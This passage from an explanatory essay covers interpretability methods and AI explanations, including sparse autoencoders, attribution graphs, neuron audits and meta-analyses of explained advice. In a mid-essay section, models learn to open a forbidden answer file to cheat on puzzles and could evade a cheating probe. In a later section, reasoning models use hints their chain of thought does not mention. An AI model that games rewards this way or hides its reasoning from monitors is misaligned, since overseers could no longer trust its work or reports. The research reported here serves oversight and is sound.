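Soon afterwards, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related ones. It also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Mint takes these figures from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722. The share with errors could be higher, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

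In February 2026, OpenAI ran an earlier model on the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after experts had commented, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, but the experts had found a mistake in one that it had been confident about. The October model is newer and presumably better, but a mathematician should still treat its unformalised results as serious conjectures with draft arguments.

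Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits its sources. The blogger Zvi recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from a version of its Astra model, which also wrote formal versions of its proofs. OpenAI had announced that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Missing citations don't make a proof wrong, but they hide where its ideas came from, which is part of what a reader needs to understand them.

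Because the results came without reasons, mathematicians now have to work through the proofs to find them, and researchers quoted by Tom's Hardware expect this to take years. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that the release had upended the world of many early-career mathematicians and wiped out whole research programmes. He added that some feared they had contributed to the results by using AI tools, and might now talk less openly about their work. A Lean proof tests whether a result is correct, not how it affects people, and the evidence for these effects is so far only testimony. Nobody has compared careers or publications with what they would have been without the release. Buckmaster is also in a dispute with OpenAI, since he accuses the company of drawing on his unpublished work, which it denies.

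### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The journalist Oliver Whang warned in the *New York Times Magazine* that a scientific discovery might stay locked inside a neural network for good (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). An attempt to extract such a discovery began with Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier takes Pleiades' internal activity as input and uses fragments of DNA, which circulate in everyone's blood, to predict whether someone has Alzheimer's disease.

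The biotechnology magazine GEN reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with 89% success, or 97% when combined with protein markers. But DNA contains a huge number of signals, and Prima Mente did not know which ones the model was using. According to Goodfire, the interpretability company that took on the problem, Prima Mente had to narrow down the signals before it could test particular markers in the laboratory or move towards approval by the US drug regulator.

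Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers split the model's internal activity into features and estimated which ones drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected the features to track methylation, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

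They then tried to predict the disease from fragment length alone, without Pleiades. They took seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that predicted the disease most consistently in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. A simple formula using those 11 scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. This score is the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5. The same procedure using methylation instead of length scored 0.55.

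With only 25 people, a single patient can noticeably change the score. Suppose 12 were patients and 13 were healthy. There are then 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and a score of 0.78 means that the formula ranked about 122 of them correctly. If it moved one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 13 more pairs would be wrong and the score would fall by about 0.08. Goodfire's 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, and the one for fragment length (0.56 to 0.95) overlaps with the one for methylation (0.29 to 0.79). Fragment length is a promising marker, but the study does not firmly establish that it is better than methylation.

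The researchers learned something new about the model, but they are less sure what they learned about the disease. Goodfire says that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's either because it reflects the illness or because it correlates with something about how the data were collected, and that only laboratory work can determine which. The study also did not follow anyone after a test result, so it does not show whether patients would benefit from the test.

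### An evolved circuit

Long before the current generation of AI, engineers had a working design they could not explain. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a computer program to evolve an electronic circuit. The program loaded random configurations onto a chip with rewirable cells, kept those that came closest to distinguishing a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, mixed and altered them, and repeated this for thousands of generations. Thompson described the result in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The circuit distinguished the tones even though it could use only 100 cells and had no clock, the component that keeps time in ordinary digital circuits.

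Thompson could confirm that the circuit worked by measuring its output, but he could not explain how it worked. It got worse when he disabled certain cells, even though they had no connection through which they should have been able to influence the output. The circuit seemed to exploit physical peculiarities of that piece of silicon, and the same configuration worked less well on a different part of the chip or outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. An engineer who knew the mechanism could have predicted both problems. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained part of the circuit's behaviour.

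Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in his field that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He thinks tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

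### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn to understand what a program has discovered. AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the game by playing itself, without human examples. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not have.

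For them a concept is a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers v. They compared positions along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions along one that it rejected, and looked for a direction that gave the preferred line a higher score. Many directions do. They chose the one that minimises

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|,

because keeping this sum small tends to set most of the numbers to zero, which leaves out whatever the concept doesn't need.

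A direction found this way might represent a concept that every strong player already knows, or one that is useless. The researchers therefore kept only directions that carried information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also checked that a second AI system, which lacked the concept, could learn it from examples and use it.

They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters, including former world champions. The players tried some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concept, and then tried again. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead brings its queen to the back rank and regroups its pieces on the other side.

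All four grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. One player, according to a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), went from solving none of four puzzles on a concept to solving two of four. With numbers that small, luck or practice could explain part of the gain. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players won more games. Still, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count it among the fairly few interpretability studies that led to a specific use and tested it.

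The grandmasters learned from examples rather than verbal explanations. Their comments suggested that they grasped some of the ideas behind the moves, but according to Newsroom America, it is difficult to judge how complete their understanding was. A player can pick up AlphaZero's habits without being able to state the rule behind them.

### Intellectual debt

In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Harvard Law School professor Jonathan Zittrain says that people who use an answer without knowing why it works take on "intellectual debt". He compares it to the technical debt programmers take on when they patch software in a hurry and leave the proper repair for later. Such debt can be worth having, and doctors have long prescribed medicines whose mechanism nobody knew. But Zittrain worries that machine learning lets everyone take on this debt at once. Without a theory, people cannot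 tell in advance when an answer will fail. The debts also interact, because one system's unexplained output becomes the next one's input. And if answers are easy to get, universities and companies may stop paying for the slow work of explaining them.

Thompson's circuit supports the first worry, since it failed in conditions that nobody could have predicted from its performance on the bench. A theorem with a sound Lean proof is different, because its truth doesn't depend on physical conditions such as temperature. Chicago Booth Review's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* raises a concern close to Zittrain's, that people are coming to depend on tools whose reasoning they can neither verify nor build on. In mathematics, Lean removes most of the risk that the result is wrong, so the remaining intellectual debt is the lack of an idea to use on the next problem.

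The withdrawn manuscripts are a small example of how debts interact, because one wrong sign damaged three papers. If other mathematicians had already relied on those papers, the damage would have spread further.

The evidence on the third worry is mixed. Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. OpenAI has since promised to fund workshops on understanding major results from AI. Prima Mente, however, paid for an explanation without such pressure, because it needed one to get a diagnostic test validated.

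Researchers have explained part of AlphaZero's play to four people, several years after the program mastered the game. Goodfire did about half of the work of explaining the Alzheimer's model when it identified the signal, but the half that matters to medicine, whether the signal is biological, is still unresolved. Explaining Nanda's small network for modular addition took one researcher a few weeks, and specialists still dispute the answer. Most of the October mathematics remains unexplained, though it is also very recent. We can't estimate from these cases what share of such results people eventually explain, because researchers seldom publish an account of a model they failed to explain.

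The people who did put resources into finding the reason needed it for a further purpose, such as getting a test approved or improving at chess. Zittrain's third worry therefore seems most serious for systems whose owners profit from the output alone. A lender whose model predicts repayment well enough has little incentive of its own to find out why, and the applicants who might want to know cannot inspect the model.

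## Laboratory experiments: how much of a general-purpose model is understood

Developers of language models have stronger reasons to look inside them than a lender has to look inside a credit-scoring model, since the lender may be content if the score predicts repayment. The same language model may advise a patient and write software for a bank, and nobody can test it beforehand on every request it will receive. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller companies such as Goodfire have employed researchers to study how models work internally.

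These researchers have explained many parts of models and many individual answers. It is harder to say what share of a model they understand, because they haven't agreed on how to measure it. Some count the prompts whose answers they can trace. Others measure the error that remains when they rebuild a model's activity from features, or count the neurons they can describe. Published figures range from less than 2% to about 90%, largely because they measure different things.

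### Rewriting activity as features

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Call one such list x. If the superposition hypothesis is right, single numbers in x mean little, so researchers try to rewrite x as a sum of a few recognisable patterns. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that they train on the activity of the first. It approximates x by

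x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a fixed starting point, each dᵢ is a direction that represents one feature, and fᵢ is a number, never negative, that gives the strength of that feature. The directions stay the same for every text, while the strengths change from word to word. Training looks for directions and strengths that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

on average over many texts. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researchers choose. They also fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions.

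The three arrows that fitted three concepts into two neurons show what the penalty does. They were d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The autoencoder can reproduce the activity (1, 0) exactly with d₁ alone or with 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃, because d₂ and d₃ add up to (−1, 0). The first version has a penalty of λ and the second 4λ, so training favours the version with one active feature.

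The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate a feature's strength, even when it has found the right direction. With λ = 0.2, setting f₁ to 1 gives a loss of 0.2. Lowering f₁ to 0.9 adds an error of 0.1² = 0.01 but reduces the penalty to 0.18, so the loss falls to 0.19. Some later designs avoid this by capping the number of active features instead, but they still trade accuracy against the number of features a person must read.

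Features come without labels, so researchers or another language model read the texts on which a feature is most active and propose one. Researchers can then turn the feature up or down and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted features this way from a one-layer language model. In May 2024, Anthropic reported doing the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already on sale. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) lists features for cities, people, chemical elements and programming syntax. The researchers also found features for Alcatraz and for *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco, near one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the bridge feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

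### What the features leave out

The researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had no estimate of how many more there were. According to Axios, they thought finding them all might take more computing power than training the model did.

Together, the features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in activity in the layer that Anthropic studied, but even a small unexplained part can matter a great deal to the output. A better test is to replace the real activity with the reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The features therefore lost much of what separates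 a large model from a smaller one, though this doesn't mean that 90% of GPT-4 was missing, because the last gains in a model's performance take the most computing power.

Both results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced both models, but nobody has shown that the unexplained remainder is gone. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has suggested that much of what neural networks contain may be unobservable "dark matter".

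Some features may also come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting values. With 131,072 features in each autoencoder, only about 30% of the features appeared across runs. A researcher with a single run could not have told which ones they were. Researchers have also extracted meaningful-looking features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Barez and colleagues list instability among the method's known failures, along with duplicate features and features that never become active.

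Labels can also make a feature seem more specific than it is. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and to some text with no logical connection to the label.

One remedy is to look for units that stay the same from run to run. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a unit needs this stability to have one consistent meaning. But its units still rarely matched human concepts one to one. The study compared them with sememes, the small components into which linguists divide word meanings, and usually needed several units to recover one sememe. Someone checking whether a model used a concept may therefore have to look for a combination of units, which a list of labelled features won't always contain.

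### Where simpler methods did better

Researchers who already know which concept they want to find don't need an autoencoder. To find a "cat" direction, for example, they average a model's activity over texts about cats and subtract its average over other texts. Projecting new activity onto that direction gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. This is one form of linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten calls "the dumbest possible technique".

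The difference of averages often works better than autoencoder features, the more sophisticated method. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the *AxBench* benchmark to compare methods for detecting and steering concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They measured detection with a ranking score on which guessing gives 0.5, as in the Alzheimer's study. The difference of averages scored about 0.94 and autoencoder features about 0.70. To test steering, they tried to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and another model graded the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, while amplifying an autoencoder feature scored less than 0.2. Orgad and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, often beat interpretability methods at steering.

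Part of the shortfall in steering came from choosing the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) improved steering results two- to threefold in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* by choosing features for their effect on the output instead of for the texts that activate them. Even with that improvement, steering would still be less effective than simply asking the model for the desired output.

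Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on some sets of requests and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe performed almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while detectors built from autoencoder features did worse. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority.

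All these tests used concepts that people had named in advance. That approach would have failed with the Alzheimer's model, because a probe for methylation could not have led the researchers to fragment length. Autoencoders are therefore more promising for discovering unexpected concepts than for monitoring known ones.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes a November 2026 experiment in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. With ordinary rewards for correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise internal activity associated with cheating, and reports that cheating fell sharply. But training could also teach a model to cheat using different internal activity that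 the probe doesn't detect. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a general danger of the approach. Goodfire has so far tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones.

### Tracing one answer

Attribution graphs are meant to explain how a model got from a question to an answer, one prompt at a time, which a list of features doesn't do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

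The researchers first train a substitute for parts of the model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features predict what a layer will produce instead of reproducing activity already present in the model. They run the substitute on a single prompt and add correction terms wherever it differs from the real model. They also freeze the attention layers, which move information between words, in the state they had on that prompt. The effect of one feature on another is then the strength of the first feature times the weight of the connection between them. For example, if a feature for Texas has a strength of 3 and is connected with a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the "Austin" feature. The researchers draw all such contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones, and group and label what is left.

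The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it on that model. In one test, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first activated features for Texas and then used these to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had gone directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", the swap should not have had this result.

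Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying themselves, so the figure doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model. Even in the successful cases, they thought the graphs captured only a fraction of the mechanism. The correction terms are unexplained, and because the attention layers are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

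Each graph also explains the choice of only one word or piece of a word. Orgad and colleagues point out that many mechanistic studies of language models have this limit, although people use these models to write long texts. A chatbot's advice on a rash may run to 300 words, and someone who traced every word would still need to work out which graphs mattered.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

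In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for reading a model's internal activity directly as words. Their "Jacobian lens" is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the average pattern of activity that makes the word more likely to appear at some later point. Popular Rationalism's *The Test That Knows It Is a Test*, an outside commentary, says the researchers averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Averaging separates words the model is generally ready to produce from those that merely fit the next position.

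In one experiment, the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it was continuing a Spanish text. The model kept writing fluent Spanish. But when they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the text, the same swap changed its answer. So the model used the representation to answer a question about the language but did not need it to write in the language.

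They also divided the representation of a concept into a part that the lens could read and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the readable part often changed the model's report, while swapping the remainder hardly ever did. When the researchers also blocked the concept from re-entering the readable part, the remainder's small effect nearly vanished. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the readable part affects the report much more than an equally large unreadable part does.

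According to the commentary, the researchers describe the readable part as a small workspace on top of a much larger volume of processing that the model cannot report on. News coverage of "hidden thoughts" went well beyond that description. The lens may show which concepts a model is ready to put into words, but much of the processing that produces the words, including what makes the Spanish fluent, happens outside that workspace.

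### The dispute over single neurons

The methods described so far assume that individual neurons are too confusing to study directly. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was largely a mistake.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he separately counts the two directions, or "poles", in which a neuron can be active: positive and negative. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Most of these neurons have two usable poles, so a neuron with one main job per pole may still do two different things.

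Cammarata cites examples as well as the audit. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response.

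He calls the process behind many such cases recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and extends to related ones. One language neuron started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the things it responded to were unrelated. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali produced words containing "pr".

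These examples are good evidence that earlier researchers gave up too soon. But a determined person can find a common thread in almost any set of things. A V shape explains why the neuron responds to both cats and cars, but before accepting that explanation, one would want to know that it also predicts the neuron's response to pictures nobody has looked at yet.

In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Zvi warns against comparing this with the new 90%, since the models and the criteria both differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison: Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain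 the increase. Better tools explain some of it, and a looser standard may explain the rest. Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation is counted and on what qualifies as one meaning, and he advises against relying on a single score.

Neel Nanda, who decoded the small addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still combine unrelated things. He also objects that, even if every label were right, knowing what each neuron usually responds to would not be enough to understand what all of them do together. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might, together with a neuron for socks, form part of a plan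 to take over the world.

### The technical paper and the replies

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The researchers tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, and Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the result.

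The team first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token. The model's loss on text rose by 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strongly active neurons. But 2.9% is an average, so the loss could have risen slightly everywhere, or by 29% on a tenth of the text and not at all on the rest.

Next, they examined each neuron's role in the larger computation by tracing what activated it and how later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do combine unrelated concepts.

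The most useful part tests whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was just random text. This test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" would be enough to separate passages about Denver from random ones even if the neuron also responded to Utah. A harder test replaced the neuron's activity with values the model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions merely sounded right.

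The paper therefore addresses the concern about invented common threads better than the essay did, at least for strong activations. It doesn't confirm the 90% figure, which came from applying a different procedure to a different model.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the general idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both hacking and the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple. It promotes the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Much of the disagreement over clean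 neurons depends on choices such as whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its output.

Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so people could read the fact in them, but no single neuron contained it.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises the technical paper and recalls that the field set out to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. Descriptions based on ordinary text may provide little information about such situations. This supports Nanda's objection, which none of the new experiments resolves.

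### When a model explains itself

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with a trace of its computation. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

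The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, and a pupil could learn from it, but the model didn't add that way. It had learned to add from one part of its training and to describe addition from human explanations, and nothing in training required its description to match its method.

Unlike that explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can contribute to it, so one might expect it to be more faithful. Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

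Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using models that had no special training in reasoning. In some tests, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often. Of 426 explanations supporting biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

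In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers indicated by a planted clue. The models learned to use the clue in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

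A model can use such hints without writing anything down, since it only has to pick the suggested letter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The model had to work through several steps to benefit from them, and those steps nearly always appeared in its chain of thought. This matters for safety because a complicated plan also takes several steps to work out, unlike following a professor's suggestion. The finding is less reassuring for an applicant who suspects that a single word in her file changed a decision.

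Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model looks far more faithful here than in the hint experiments, so no single rate describes how faithful a model is.

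These rates come from models that developers have since replaced, and there is no reason to assume that newer ones are better. Booth reports that models increasingly solve problems without writing out the work in their chain of thought. OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning its chain of thought is less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

### Whether newer models are harder to understand

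Larger models may have neurons that are easier to describe. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones different neurons specialised in particular kinds. He also found that changing the model's design, but not its size or training data, made almost every neuron in the last layer readable. So how hard a model is to understand depends partly on how developers design it.

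But a larger model also uses more neurons for each answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons. Answers may therefore become harder to explain as models grow, even if individual neurons become easier to label. The models in this study had at most 35 billion parameters, and Cammarata's claim that his findings hold for models with trillions is still preliminary.

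AI agents can do much of the labelling, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, so the number of neurons is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Somebody still has to check the labels and work out what thousands of them mean together. Frequent releases of new models add to this work, because each model may need its own catalogue of features.

Lack of access is a harder problem to solve. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and internal activity, and companies usually keep these secret for their most capable models. Anthropic can trace Claude's internal activity, but a hospital or regulator that uses Claude cannot, and nobody outside these companies knows how far the results on open models apply to closed ones. Outsiders can vary a closed model's input and compare the outputs, or read the model's own explanation. A doctor or loan officer deciding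 whether to follow the model's advice will usually have only the explanation.

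## Experiments with people: when an explanation improves a decision

Researchers test whether an explanation helps a doctor or loan officer by giving people cases with known answers, such as old loans or photographs of birds, and counting how many they get right.

### Three groups and two comparisons

The standard experiment randomly assigns participants to three groups. The first group decides alone, the second sees an AI system's advice, and the third sees the same advice with an explanation. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used this design for a task with two possible answers. The advice tended to improve people's decisions, but adding an explanation did not improve them further.

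Comparing the third group with the second isolates the explanation, because nothing else differs between them. The third group differs from the first in two ways, since it has both the advice and the explanation. If A is a group's average number of correct decisions, then

A(explained advice) − A(alone) = [A(advice) − A(alone)] + [A(explained advice) − A(advice)].

Suppose people get 60 cases out of 100 right on their own, 69 with an AI's advice, and 69 when the advice comes with an explanation. The advice accounts for the whole gain of nine cases, and the explanation adds nothing. A company that tested its explained system only against unaided staff could report the gain accurately but wrongly credit the explanations.

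### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks and scales, the analyst first divides each difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores on a test of 100 cases have a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.5 means five more correct decisions on average.

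Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled results from nine articles. People who saw an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people without AI, but no better than people who saw the advice without an explanation.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles, which contained 33 experiments. Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 compared with no AI (about 4,589 participants) and by 0.09 compared with advice alone (7,706 participants). On the test of 100 cases, those effects would be about five extra correct decisions and about one, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller effect runs from 0.01 to 0.16, so it just excludes zero. An earlier, smaller version of the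 analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), also found an effect of 0.09 but had too few experiments to rule out zero.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had properly randomised participants, dropped some of them afterwards or reported results selectively. The explanation's benefit over advice alone was 0.05 in the experiments with low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the four high-risk experiments, out of 33 in total, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. In the comparison with no AI, by contrast, the experiments with the lowest risk of bias found the larger gains, although that difference could be due to chance. The benefit of the advice therefore looks reliable, but the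 explanation adds very little on average.

The kind of explanation doesn't seem to make much difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples had an effect of 0.07, and counterfactuals (changes to the input that would have changed the output) had an effect of −0.02. These differences were not statistically significant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked whether people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. In 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, the combination beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

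The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports much the same pattern from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. This time, though, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This result compares different experiments, not the same advice with and without an explanation, so the experiments with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

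| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice against no AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
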